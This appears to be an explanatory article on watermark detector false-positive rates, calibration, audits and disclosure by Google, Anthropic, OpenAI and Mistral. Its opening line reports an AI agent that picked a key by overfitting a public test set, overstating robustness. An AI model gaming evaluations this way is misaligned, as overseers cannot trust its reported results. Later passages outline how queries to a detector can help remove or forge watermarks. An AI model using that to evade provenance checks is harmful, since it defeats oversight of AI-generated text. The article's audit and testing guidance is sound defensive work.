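Key screening must select for a low FPR and use different data from the final test. One of the AI agents in *AutoMark* chose the key with the highest detection rate on a public test set. Its watermark appeared to survive paraphrasing in 100% of cases, but the worst result with new random keys was 92%.

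When the provider changes its key, the audit needs a new count. A provider that gives every customer a separate key can't realistically run two million passages for each of them. If it had 10,000 customers and bad keys were as common as Dao and colleagues found for green lists on web text, nearly 1,000 customers would have a bad key. Such a provider has more reason to adopt the stricter threshold, or to use a wider context and screen each key on code and templates.

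## Setting the threshold from a sample of unmarked content

The stricter nominal rate that guards against unlucky keys requires a formula. Without one, the operator can run the detector on a sample of unmarked content and set the threshold just above nearly all the scores. This method, called calibration, also corrects for an unlucky key, because the operator scores the sample with the key in use. But the correction holds only for content that resembles the sample, and a false-positive limit of one in 100,000 requires a very large sample.

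### Why operators calibrate SynthID's learned score

SynthID-Text's tournament has several layers. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, generally used 30. In one version, every candidate token has a g-value of 0 or 1 in each layer, and the higher value wins. In unmarked text, each g-value is as likely to be 0 as 1, so the mean score of a passage should be close to 0.5. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, derive the threshold for T tokens and m layers as

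0.5 + z / (2√(mT)),

where z is 2.33 for a nominal rate of 1% and 4.26 for one in 100,000. For 256 tokens and 30 layers, the stricter threshold is about 0.524.

The mean score gives every layer the same weight, although later layers carry less of the watermark because each layer leaves less randomness in the choice of words. Omidi and colleagues prove that beyond a certain number of layers, further ones add only noise to the mean. The learned, or Bayesian, score avoids this problem because the detector learns from examples how much evidence to expect from each layer. It then compares how probable the observed g-values are in watermarked and unmarked text. In tests by Dao and colleagues on 1,000-token passages at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the learned score detected practically all watermarked text and the mean score detected 97.8%.

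Omidi and colleagues also give an approximate threshold for the learned score, but it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which may fit poorly at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Operators therefore usually set the threshold from a sample of unmarked content.

### Turning a rank into a p-value

With n calibration items, the conformal p-value of a new item is

p = (1 + number of calibration items that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

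If four of 9,999 calibration items score at least as high as the new item, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.05%. The added 1 counts the new item itself. Without it, an item that scored higher than the whole sample would have a p-value of zero, which no finite sample can justify.

This works for any score because it uses only the ranking. If the new item is unmarked and exchangeable with the calibration items, meaning they all behave like draws from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. Its chance of being among the top k of n + 1 items is therefore k/(n + 1), or less if scores tie. The FPR then stays within its limit for the key in use, which most watermark formulas can't guarantee. However, the limit holds only on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, and a particular sample can give a threshold that is too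 low.

Exchangeability can also fail if the operator calibrates on texts that it already used to train the learned score. Those texts may score lower than new ones, which would make the threshold too low. Windows from the same document add less information than separate documents do.

### How many items a strict limit needs

With n calibration items, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with a false-positive limit of one in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 calibration items to flag anything. With exactly that many, it flags only content that scores higher than every item in the sample, so the threshold depends on the single highest-scoring item.

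The size of the resulting error follows from the binomial distribution. Let F be the true FPR when the threshold is the k-th highest calibration score. F exceeds a rate x exactly when fewer than k of the n calibration items come from the highest-scoring share x of all unmarked content. Each item comes from that share with probability x, so

P(F > x) = Σ C(n, i) × xⁱ × (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

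F therefore follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. In a spreadsheet, the probability that F exceeds x is 1−BETA.DIST(x, k, n−k+1, TRUE). The average of F is k/(n + 1), which matches the result of the ranking argument.

When k is 1, the sum has one term, (1 − x)ⁿ. With 99,999 items, the chance that the true FPR exceeds one in 100,000 is therefore about 37%, and the chance that it exceeds three in 100,000 is about 5%. Larger samples make large errors much rarer:

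| Calibration items | Threshold set at | FPR above 1 in 100,000 | FPR above 1.5 in 100,000 | FPR above 3 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,999 | Highest score | 37% | 22% | 5% |
| 999,999 | 10th highest | 46% | 7% | under 0.01% |
| 9,999,999 | 100th highest | 49% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The chance of exceeding the limit at all approaches one half, because each of these thresholds aims exactly at the limit. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the true FPR is within the limit has to aim lower:

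| Calibration items | Threshold set at | Average true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Highest score | 3.3 per million |
| 475,000 | 2nd highest | 4.2 per million |
| 916,000 | 5th highest | 5.5 per million |
| 1,945,000 | 13th highest | 6.7 per million |

These sample sizes match those in the audit's plans for counting false flags because the calculation is the same. A larger sample lets the operator set the threshold closer to the limit and so detect more watermarked text.

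Even the last plan doesn't prepare a detector well for an audit. Suppose the maker sets the threshold at the 13th highest of 1,945,000 scores, and the auditor then tests the same number of new passages from the same source and allows up to 12 flags. The detector passes if the 13th highest calibration score is above the 13th highest new score. Either score is equally likely to be the higher one, so the chance of passing is 50%. Setting the threshold at the 8th highest calibration score would raise that chance to about 87%.

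Protecting against bad keys by calibrating to a much stricter nominal rate would be impractical. Dao and colleagues note that an advertised false-positive rate of 1% would require about 40,000 calibration passages per key. By the same rule, an advertised rate of one in 100,000 would require 40 billion.

### When the content differs from the sample

Dao and colleagues calibrated each of 1,000 keys on 10,000 web pages at a nominal rate of 1%. At that rate, the threshold is the 100th highest score, and sampling error usually changes the true FPR by no more than about a fifth. They then ran the detectors on other content. These are the average rates for SynthID's learned score:

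| Unmarked text | FPR at a nominal 1% | FPR at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Similar web pages | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Patents | 1.3% | 8.1% |
| Scientific papers | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| Chat logs | 7.7% | 29.6% |
| Emails | 10.7% | 26.3% |
| European Parliament debates | 20.4% | 54.7% |
| Court opinions | 20.8% | 31.9% |
| Python code | 34.1% | 70.0% |

After the same calibration, the mean score's false-positive rate (FPR) averaged between 0.99% and 1.01% on every collection. Both scores use g-values from the same watermark, so the failure must come from how the learned score combines them. Unlucky keys don't explain it either, since all 1,000 keys had an FPR above 1.5% on code, emails, chat logs, court opinions and parliamentary debates, while none did on Wikipedia. An auditor could have found the problem on code by testing one key on 20 Python files, which would produce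 about seven false flags.

One possible cause is the number of scored tokens. The learned score adds up the evidence from each of them, and in unmarked text each token counts slightly against the watermark on average. Unmarked passages with fewer scored tokens therefore tend to score higher. Suppose the total for unmarked passages with 1,000 scored tokens averages −32, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold for an FPR of 1% is then about −13.4. With only 500 scored tokens, the average would be −16 and the standard deviation 5.7, and about 32% of unmarked passages would exceed that threshold.

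At a nominal 5%, this example gives an FPR of 69%, so it comes close to both results for code. But the example has two adjustable numbers, so it could easily be made to fit both. Repetition, which reduces the number of scored tokens when a detector skips repeats, also may not explain the results for all the other collections. Patents, for instance, repeat many phrases but had an FPR of only 1.3%. An auditor can test the explanation by plotting the FPR against the number of scored tokens. If the example describes code accurately, a threshold calibrated on web pages to an FPR of one in 100,000 would falsely flag about 70 in 100,000 Python files.

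In the guide to its published code, Google DeepMind recommends computing thresholds for specific token lengths when the operator uses a weighted mean score on texts of different lengths. Length-specific thresholds are at least as necessary for a summed score.

### How calibration creates bad keys

For watermarks that do have a formula, calibration helped on content similar to the calibration sample but often did harm on other content. Dao and colleagues calibrated the text detectors on web pages and the image detectors on everyday photographs. The next table gives the share of bad keys, meaning keys with an FPR above 1.5% when the nominal rate is 1%.

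| Watermark | Content tested | Threshold from the formula | Calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Similar web pages | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| Green list | Python code | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| Green list | Parliamentary debates | 5.9% | 22.9% |
| SynthID-Text, mean score | Python code | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| textGrain, rebuilt | Python code | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Stable Signature | Similar photographs | 8.0% | 0% |
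| Stable Signature | Pictures of textures | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Tree-Ring | Similar photographs | 0% | 0.2% |
| Tree-Ring | Web page screenshots | 4.8% | 30.4% |
| Tree-Ring | Chest X-rays | 4.3% | 40.1% |

Calibrating on web pages raises the threshold for a green-list key that raises their scores and lowers it for a key that lowers them. Code written by people may exceed the lowered threshold, because the key may not lower the scores of code as well. If keys shift scores on web pages and on code by similar amounts, with a correlation r between the two shifts, calibrating on web pages multiplies the variance of the shift on code, relative to the threshold, by 2(1 − r). This reduces the variance only if r is above one half. For the green list, the average correlation between a key's FPRs on two collections was only about one third.

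Calibration can also remove a useful safety margin. Tree-Ring's formula set a threshold strict enough to keep the average FPR below 0.5% even on chest X-rays, against a nominal rate of 1%. Calibrating the detector to flag 1% of everyday photographs lowered the threshold and raised the average FPR on X-rays to 1.52%. The lower threshold barely improved detection, because Tree-Ring already detected practically every watermarked image.

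### How quickly a sample goes out of date

Dao and colleagues tested how long a calibrated threshold stays accurate. They used web pages and photographs from each year between 2013 and 2025, calibrating every key on one year and testing it on every later year. The share of bad keys grew steadily with the gap in years for the green list, Gumbel-max and TextSeal, more slowly for GaussMark, and fastest for SynthID's learned score. Stable Signature showed the same trend on photographs. The share hardly changed for SynthID's mean score, textGrain, Tree-Ring and VideoSeal.

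The result for a one-year gap is an average over 12 pairs of years, but only one pair is 12 years apart, so the trend is less certain at long gaps. The experiment also can't separate changes in how people write from changes in which pages the web crawler collected. An operator has to deal with both, since the mix of submitted texts changes too.

### Do these results apply to Google and Anthropic?

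Dao and colleagues suspect that Google runs the learned score because they read the SynthID-Text paper as concentrating on it, but this is unconfirmed. The suspicion is reasonable, since Dathathri and colleagues propose the learned score for use with speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, and production systems often use this technique to save time. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) describes comparing a text's scores with the patterns expected of watermarked and unwatermarked text. That description could fit several detectors, so it doesn't settle the question.

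Anthropic hasn't disclosed the settings for Claude's version of SynthID-Text, according to BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text*. If Anthropic uses the mean score, the 34% figure doesn't apply to it. Even a company that uses the learned score may have calibrated it on a much broader sample than web pages, or set different thresholds for different text lengths.

Dao and colleagues also trained one learned detector for all 1,000 keys, whereas Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes training a detector for a specific watermark configuration. This difference probably matters little, because g-values behave alike under different keys and the researchers calibrated each key separately. Their results therefore show that a plausible setup of the published detector fails badly on some content, but they don't give the FPR of any company's service.

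Neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have replied publicly to the study by early December 2026. Anthropic warns on its help page that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" because Claude may have only edited the text or someone may have changed it afterwards. The page gives no FPR and doesn't mention false flags on unmarked text.

### Using a separate threshold for each kind of content

An operator could calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of content, such as prose, code or legal text, and apply the matching one to each submission. This addresses the failure on code directly, but each kind needs its own sample. With eight kinds and a false-positive limit of one in 100,000, the smallest samples that give 95% confidence for each kind total 2.4 million items.

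The software also has to identify the type of content correctly. If it misclassified 5% of Python files as web pages, and SynthID's learned score flagged 34% of those and 1% of the rest, the FPR on code would be about 2.7% instead of 1%. The operator should sort the calibration items with the same software, so that each threshold accounts for these errors. A document that mixes prose and code may fit neither threshold.

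The operator can avoid the sorting by using the highest of these thresholds for all content. This keeps the FPR within the limit for any mixture of the tested kinds, since the overall rate is their weighted average. But it makes the detector stricter than necessary on most content. Extrapolating from the rates at 5% and 1% suggests that lowering the learned score's FPR on code to 1% would require a threshold with an FPR of roughly one in 10,000 on web pages. Neither approach limits the FPR on kinds of content that the operator left out.

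### Recalibrating and monitoring

Regular recalibration deals with gradual change, but it needs recent text, some of which may carry the watermark. Watermarked text in the sample raises the threshold and makes the detector miss more watermarked text. Suppose the detector in the running example sets its threshold from 99,999 passages, ten of which carry the watermark. The highest-scoring of those ten would have about 178 green tokens on average. Setting the threshold at that count would reduce the TPR from about 70% to about 6%.

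Each recalibration also gives the threshold a new random error, so an audit of the old threshold no longer applies if the new one is lower. Raising the threshold cannot increase the FPR on any given content.

Operators can watch for sudden changes between recalibrations, but the total share of flagged items is a poor signal of them. If 1% of submissions carry the watermark and the TPR is 90%, an increase in the FPR from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 raises the share of flagged items from 0.90% to 1.00%. An 11% rise in the use of the watermarked model would have the same effect.

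A better check is to run the detector each month on 10,000 new items known to be unmarked and count how many exceed a looser threshold, such as the one for a 1% false-positive rate. A correct detector should flag about 100, so 150 would be a clear warning. Counting at the real threshold would be useless because the expected number of false positives is only 0.1.

The operator can also score real submissions with decoy keys that no model has used. Every flag under a decoy key is false, even if the text carries the real watermark, so the operator doesn't have to prove that the text is unmarked. This would quickly reveal a fault that affects every key, such as the learned score's failure on code, and it tests the content that people submit. It can't reveal a bias specific to the real key, so the operator still needs the sample of known origin to check for that.

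### Refusing to judge unfamiliar content

Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit* quotes Google's description of a detector that uses two adjustable thresholds to classify content as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. The detector returns "uncertain" only for scores between the thresholds, so it would still label an unmarked Python file "watermarked" if the file scored above the upper one.

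To avoid that error, the software must determine from the text itself whether it resembles the calibration sample. It could check the language, the number of scored tokens and the share of repeated phrases, and abstain when any of them falls outside the sample's range. Abstaining on code may lose fairly few detections because, as Anthropic notes, code usually carries less of the watermark. But these checks can miss an unfamiliar text that resembles the sample on those features, so the operator still has to test the complete procedure on many kinds of content.

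### Returning to a formula

Dao and colleagues recommend against using calibrated detectors where a false positive would do serious harm. For SynthID-Text, the replacement would be the mean score. With the threshold set by the mean score's formula at a nominal 1%, the average FPR over keys was 0.97% to 0.99% on all 11 collections. At 1,000 tokens, the switch lowers TPR by about two percentage points, or by about seven with the stricter nominal rate that guards against bad keys.

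An alternative to both scores is to compare the whole set of token scores, not only their average, with the distribution expected in unmarked text. He, Shang and colleagues (2025) do this with eight standard tests in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*. They use each token's average g-value as its score, which has a known distribution in unmarked text when the g-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of these tests have only approximate p-values, which become accurate for long texts, and experiments with 1,000 documents per task can't confirm them at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

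The provider may also be able to keep the learned score. Once training is finished, the score depends only on the g-values, which in unmarked text behave like coin tosses when averaged over keys. The provider can therefore generate random g-values for passages with any number of scored tokens and compute their learned scores. Of ten million simulated passages, about 100 would score above a threshold with an FPR of one in 100,000. The provider can set a separate threshold for each length this way without any calibration texts, but it must still test its own key on real content.

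The operator in the running example already has a formula for the threshold, so it can use calibration purely as a safeguard by calculating both thresholds and applying the higher one. In the experiments by Dao and colleagues at a nominal 1%, this rule would have left at most 0.1% of green-list keys bad on similar web pages. On Python code, at most 7.5% would have been bad, compared with 23.8% after calibration alone. For Tree-Ring on chest X-rays, the share would have been at most 4.3% instead of 40.1%.

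## Why published audits matter for trust in provenance claims

A provider can test its key on millions of passages and set its threshold carefully, but people outside the company can't take that testing into account unless the provider publishes the results. Otherwise, they see only the verdict on one file. In 2026, several public disputes over Google's SynthID image detector showed how little an outsider can conclude from a single verdict.

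### Disputed flags in public use

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported on October 21, 2026 that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said the labels were wrong. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

Full Fact is right to call the images only "apparently real", because a denial doesn't prove that nobody used AI on them. The update doesn't establish the cause either. A company in this position might raise the detector's threshold, repair the software that displays the results, or reword the answers. Only raising the threshold would change the detector's own false-positive rate (FPR).

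Fact-checkers also rely on the tool. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* examined a picture shared as a photograph of a march on May 16. The picture had been online since at least February, so it couldn't show the march. The article also reported a SynthID watermark as evidence that Google's AI had made or edited the picture. A false positive would have undermined that second conclusion but not the first.

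Two other disputes involved Gemini, Google's chatbot, which sends a file to the detector and then puts the result into words. In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk described a reproducible fault. He had Gemini create a picture and a video, and he took a real photograph and a real video. He opened four chats, uploaded one real and one AI-generated file to each, and asked about the watermark after each upload. In all four chats, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file. His colleagues saw the same pattern with other files, even when the first was an image and the second a video. On July 16, 2026, Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

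A fault like this can cause far more false flags than the detector's own errors, and a test of the detector alone would miss it. Suppose that 10% of uploads carry the watermark and the detector never makes a mistake. If Gemini repeats its first answer, it will falsely flag 10% of the unmarked files that people upload second, which is 10,000 times the rate advertised in the running example.

The cause of an earlier case is still unknown. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes three checks of an image the White House had posted in January, which appeared to show the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. In the first check, Gemini reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI, and The Intercept published a story based on this. Google then said it couldn't reproduce the result, so the reporters tried again. In the second check, Gemini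 didn't mention SynthID and called the image an authentic photograph, and in the third, it reported that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI.

Somebody had evidently altered the image, since a government minister had posted a version in which Levy Armstrong looked composed, and the White House did not dispute the alteration. But whoever did so may not have used Google's AI. Either the first check wrongly detected a watermark or the later checks missed a real one, and The Intercept couldn't determine which. The fault Schenk found doesn't obviously explain the case, because repeating an earlier answer should have made the checks agree.

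### Tracing a disputed flag

A disputed flag has four likely explanations, and only two of them involve an error by the detection service:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | How an audit should count it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector made an error | It also flags the original camera file, and nothing suggests that AI processed the file | False positive |
| The interface misreported the result | The answer changes in a new session, or a standalone tool disagrees | False positive of the service, but not of the detector |
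| The poster used AI and denies it | The editing history or signed metadata records the AI tool | Correct flag |
| The poster didn't know that AI had edited the file | The camera file is clean, but a version that an app or colleague processed is flagged | Correct flag |

The last explanation is easy to overlook. A politician may truthfully say that they never used AI, although a staff member removed a passer-by from the photograph with a generative editing tool. To separate the four, an investigator can work through these steps:

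1. Save the exact file, the question, the answer and the time. Google repeatedly asked The Intercept for the wording of its first question, but the reporters hadn't kept it.
2. Repeat the check in a new session and, if possible, in a standalone tool. Include one file that certainly has the watermark and one that certainly doesn't, as Schenk did.
3. Ask for the original camera file and every later version, and check each one. The first version that the detector flags shows which step to examine.
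4. Repeat that step on a new photograph from the same phone or app. If the detector flags the new photograph too, the software probably added a watermark or changed the image in a way that confuses the detector.
5. Ask the provider for the score, the threshold and the version of the detector.

The fourth step can leave two explanations open, and outsiders often can't tell which is right without the fifth. A score just above the threshold is weak evidence of a watermark. A score typical of watermarked images makes a chance error very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a systematic fault, such as a key that matches a pattern common in one phone's photographs. The provider can check for this by scoring many ordinary photographs from that phone with the same key.

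Disputes over text need the same steps, with drafts in place of camera files. If the detector flags only the version Claude tidied, as could happen with the press releases Axios described, it has probably found a real watermark.

### Why a few cases give no rate

Even if Google's detector was wrong about all five images in Full Fact's investigation, nobody could calculate its false-positive rate from them, because the rate also depends on how many unmarked images people had checked. Five false flags among 500 unmarked images would give a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. Five among 500,000 would give a rate of 10 per million, with an interval of 3 to 23 per million.

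Fact-checkers mostly examine pictures that somebody already doubts, and a false positive on a politician's photograph attracts far more attention than a correct result or a false positive on a holiday snapshot. Readers can't tell from a few well-known errors whether a detector's false-positive rate is very low or high. Even an excellent detector would produce false positives every day at the number of checks Google handles, but most people whose pictures are wrongly flagged will never contact a journalist.

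Reported false positives become informative if the investigators also publish how many images they tested. Suppose they chose 1,000 politicians' photographs by a fixed rule, confirmed that none had the watermark, and found that the detector flagged five. A detector with an independent one in 100,000 chance of flagging each photograph would flag five or more in less than one in a trillion such tests. This result would rule out that rate for politicians' photographs, even though 1,000 images are too few to confirm it.

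### What the providers have published

Nemecek and colleagues distinguish evidence about a watermark family, which is a published method that anyone can test, from evidence about a deployment, which is a company's own model, key and settings. Most published evidence is about families. In September 2026, they found that no company had reported its deployment's error rates for the full volume of text it checks.

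Google has published the most about its method. The SynthID-Text paper in *Nature* and the accompanying code let outsiders test this family of watermarks. The paper also reports an experiment on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, but the experiment compared users' reactions to text with and without the watermark, so it gives no FPR. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google also ran it without outside checks and reported only aggregate results.

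Anthropic's help page lists six reasons its detector may miss Claude's text, including heavy editing, a very short passage, and non-default sampling settings on six older models. The page doesn't give a false-positive rate, test set, threshold or minimum length. According to Android Authority, Anthropic promised in August that a detection API was coming "soon", and the private preview followed.

OpenAI has published detection rates at its target FPR of 1%, including the effect of editing. For 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. These figures are useful, but they describe watermarked text, so they don't confirm the target FPR.

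The 1% target is also a thousand times looser than the one-in-100,000 limit in the running example. If the scores of marked and unmarked passages followed bell curves of equal width, tightening the target to that limit would reduce the detection rate for psychology passages from about 80% to 14% at 200 tokens, and from about 95% to 39% at 400. Real scores may be distributed differently, so a buyer who needs the stricter limit should ask for the detection rate at that limit.

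The main disclosures compare as follows:

| System | False-positive rate | Published tests | Key, threshold and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, text | None for the deployed detector | Research tests of the method, and user reactions to nearly 20 million responses | Method and code are public, but the deployed key and settings are not |
| Google, images | 0.1% in research on a variant for partners | Detection after edits | Deployed threshold undisclosed |
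| Anthropic, text | None | None on its help page | No threshold or minimum length |
| OpenAI, text | 1% target | Detection by subject and length, and after edits | Results at 200 and 400 tokens, but details of the deployed detector are not public |
| Mistral, text | 0.1% | Detection on 256-token outputs | Threshold follows from a p-value formula |

Mistral reports that a computer has checked proofs about its watermark, and describes its p-values as exact and conservative. This is strong evidence that the mathematics is correct, but the proofs apply to the real detector only as far as their assumptions do. Mistral or an auditor therefore still has to run the detector with the deployed key on real text.

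The providers' figures are also hard to compare. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two open models at an FPR of 1% and detected only 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's watermark is twice as strong, because the models and subjects differed. Nemecek and colleagues also used a SynthID setting that protects text quality and a detector that takes the plain mean of the g-values. A fair comparison needs the same kinds of text, lengths and threshold rule for every watermark.

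Results may not transfer between languages. Xiang Li, first author on the textGrain paper, told 樊 that settings tuned on English can't simply be reused for Chinese and that the entropy budget would need retuning. He was talking about the software that adds the watermark, but detectors also need separate tests for each language, since repetition raises error rates much more in some languages than in others.

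The United Nations University argues that false positives are less likely than people suppose, because a model's possible outputs vastly outnumber those with the watermark pattern, so a human text is unlikely to match by accident. This is a good reason to expect that a low FPR is achievable for long passages, but it doesn't give the rate, because the threshold determines how close a match counts. If the threshold is set for a rate of 1%, about one unmarked text in 100 will match closely enough, however many possible texts there are. People also reuse phrases and templates, so their texts aren't random picks from all the possible ones.

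### What European rules require of detectors

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires technical solutions for marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it sets no maximum false-positive rate.

A separate code of practice describes how to comply. The European Commission's June 10 notice, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), calls the code voluntary and describes it as a set of practical steps. About 190 organisations, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed it by August 2, according to Nemecek and colleagues.

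The code's signatories commit to providing detection systems. By the same account, the code doesn't specify a shared test protocol, an independent auditor, a common interface, or separate results for each language and group of users. Nemecek and colleagues write that detectors still need disclosed calibration and guaranteed error rates, among other things. A provider's signature therefore isn't evidence that its detector meets a false-positive limit of one in 100,000.

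The code does seem to affect who can run the detectors. Anthropic describes its private preview as part of its commitments under the code, and its list of eligible groups doesn't mention people accused over their writing. A university might therefore have access to the detector when the student it accuses doesn't. Nemecek and colleagues warn that people who are accused can challenge a flag only through tools the provider controls, and they call for a way to dispute results that doesn't depend on the provider alone.

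The United Nations University says the code's glossary excludes texts of fewer than 200 tokens from the marking rules. People can still submit shorter texts to a detector, though, and it can still flag them. The 256-token passages in the running example are only slightly above the limit.

The rules could become more specific, because Article 50(7) allows the Commission to adopt binding common rules if it finds the code inadequate. Nemecek and colleagues see such rules and guidance from the US standards agency NIST as possible routes to a shared protocol, though neither had produced one by September 2026.

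### What a provider can keep secret

A provider has good reasons to keep its watermark key secret. Anyone who has the key can write text that carries the watermark and then accuse someone else of using AI to write it. They can also check which words to change to remove the watermark.

Open access to the detector creates a weaker version of both risks. An attacker can try to remove a watermark by editing a passage and resubmitting it until the flag disappears, or to forge one by trying different words and keeping those that raise the score. A yes-or-no answer reveals less per query than a score, but an attacker can still learn from many answers.

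Secrecy offers limited protection against watermark removal. In OpenAI's tests, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms let 83% of texts escape detection, and a person can do this without the detector. With access to it, they would mainly learn when they could stop editing. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing a watermark's settings wouldn't make removal easier, because the attacks that work, such as paraphrasing, don't use them.

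That argument applies less fully to forgery. Dao and colleagues cite research that found watermarks based on only a few preceding tokens are easier to steal or fake. A provider that discloses its context width tells forgers how hard the task is and which patterns to study. Google has published its full method, and OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, so both evidently accept some of this risk as long as the key stays secret.

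Rijo reports that OpenAI gave a different reason for restricting its detector: the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, which is a concern about how people would use the results. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) likewise says that text watermarking and detection still have "significant limitations". This is a reasonable argument for keeping an unreliable tool away from people who might accuse someone because of one flag, but not for withholding error rates, since approved users can make the same mistake and need those rates to avoid it.

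Most of the information in a published audit is of little use to an attacker. The false-positive count, the kinds of text, the passage length and the date don't help anyone calculate a score without the key. An attacker who knows the threshold knows how many green tokens a passage can contain before it is flagged, but not which tokens are green. A list of flagged human texts is slightly more useful to a forger, who might copy a phrase from it, so an auditor could share the full list only with other researchers.

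Dao and colleagues recommend that designers of future watermarks report the data they used for calibration and how the false-positive rate varies across many keys and several kinds of content. A provider can publish this variation without revealing its own key, since the experiment uses random keys. Customers could then see how much the false-positive rate depends on which key is drawn.

Checkable claims can settle disputes quickly. When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, some users suspected hidden characters. The company denied using any, and people could check the output character by character. Nemecek and colleagues report that the evidence supported the denial. But nobody outside the company could check its claims about the detector, and Nemecek and colleagues argue that this lack of evidence encouraged people to assume the worst.

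### Testing a detector from outside

An approved organisation can test the key, threshold and software that people depend on by submitting unmarked passages to the live detector, without seeing the key. If it submits them through the same interface as ordinary users, it tests the interface too.

The main obstacle is the number of queries an audit needs. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, testing 1,945,000 passages would take more than five years. At ten a second, it would take a little over two days. That many queries closely resembles an attempt to steal the watermark, so the auditor and the provider need to agree on the test beforehand. The provider can reduce the risk of theft by accepting only passages from a fixed set, which prevents the auditor from adapting each query to the last answer.

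Giving the auditor scores also helps, because a pilot test can then check looser thresholds as well as the one used in deployment. Nemecek and colleagues suggest giving scores to accredited auditors even if the public gets only a verdict.

If the provider knows that it is being tested, it could cheat by using a stricter threshold or deleting embarrassing flags. The following procedure makes this harder:

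1. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its key, code and threshold before the test. The fingerprint is a hash of these files together with a long random number, so it reveals nothing about them, but changing any file would change it.
2. The auditor publishes a similar fingerprint of the test passages and the plan for analysing them.
3. The auditor mixes in perhaps 10,000 watermarked passages, made by asking the provider's model to rewrite documents like those in the unmarked set.
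4. The provider returns a result for every passage without knowing which are marked.
5. The auditor separates the two groups and counts the flags in each.

Suppose the detector correctly flags 6,500 marked passages and wrongly flags 70 unmarked ones. If the provider deleted 70 flags at random, it would remove fewer than one false flag on average. If it raised the threshold instead, the true-positive rate would fall, and the auditor would notice by submitting other passages from the same marked group through an ordinary account on another day.

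A provider that keeps its model's past outputs could still search them for the marked passages and work out which flags are false. Running the test on a computer that the auditor supervises would prevent this. An independent expert could later confirm, under a confidentiality agreement, that the fingerprint matches the deployed files.

After the test, the auditor should publish the list of sources, the rules for choosing passages and the flag counts, so that others can repeat the work. The provider will then have seen the passages, so the next audit needs new ones.

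### A one-page audit report

An audit report for the running example could look like the one below, which uses invented counts. The maker has raised the threshold from 163 to 164 green tokens to give the detector a better chance of passing, and the auditor has used smaller tests for kinds of text that are hard to collect.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most one false flag per 100,000 unmarked passages of 256 tokens, for every kind of text |
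| Rule, fixed in advance | At most 12 flags in 1,945,000 passages or 4 in 916,000. For non-native writers, no flags in 37,000, which confirms only one in 10,000 |
| Unmarked content | 11,594,000 documents of known date or origin, without near-copies |
| Windows | One random 256-token window per document, submitted without the surrounding text |
| Key | The deployed key, matched to its published fingerprint. The result covers no other key |
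| Threshold | 164 green tokens out of 256, counting repeated pairs once. If fewer pairs count, the detector applies the same p-value limit |
| TPR at this threshold | 65% of 10,000 unedited watermarked passages (95% interval 64% to 66%) |
| Exclusions | 412 passages from a news site whose editing records showed that it used the watermarked model. The detector had flagged three of them |
| Access | Live service, with scores, at ten passages a second for about 13 days |
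| Date and version | November 2–15, 2026. Detector 2.1, tokenizer 5 |
| Expiry | Any change to the key, tokenizer or code, or any lowering of the threshold |

The results for each kind of text are:

| Kind of text | Share of submissions | Passages | False flags | FPR per million (95% interval) | One in 100,000 confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English prose | 70% | 1,945,000 | 8 | 4.1 (1.8 to 8.1) | Yes |
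| Code | 10% | 1,945,000 | 10 | 5.1 (2.5 to 9.5) | Yes |
| Other languages | 8% | 1,945,000 | 9 | 4.6 (2.1 to 8.8) | Yes |
| English by non-native writers | 5% | 37,000 | 0 | 0 (0 to 100) | No, only one in 10,000 |
| Unmarked AI output | 3% | 1,945,000 | 7 | 3.6 (1.4 to 7.4) | Yes |
| Legal and template text | 2% | 1,945,000 | 31 | 15.9 (10.8 to 22.6) | No |
| Lists and tables | 1% | 916,000 | 3 | 3.3 (0.7 to 9.6) | Yes |
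| Output with other providers' marks | 1% | 916,000 | 2 | 2.2 (0.3 to 7.9) | Yes |

The last part of the report interprets these counts:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Average, weighted by submissions | 4.2 per million. It would be 9.2 if the rate for non-native writers were at the top of its interval |
| Worst kind of text | Legal and template text. Of its 31 flagged passages, 19 contain the same disclaimer, so the flags are not independent and the interval is too narrow |
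| Finding | The detector meets the advertised limit on six kinds of text. The maker should not advertise it for legal text, or for non-native writers until a larger test confirms it |
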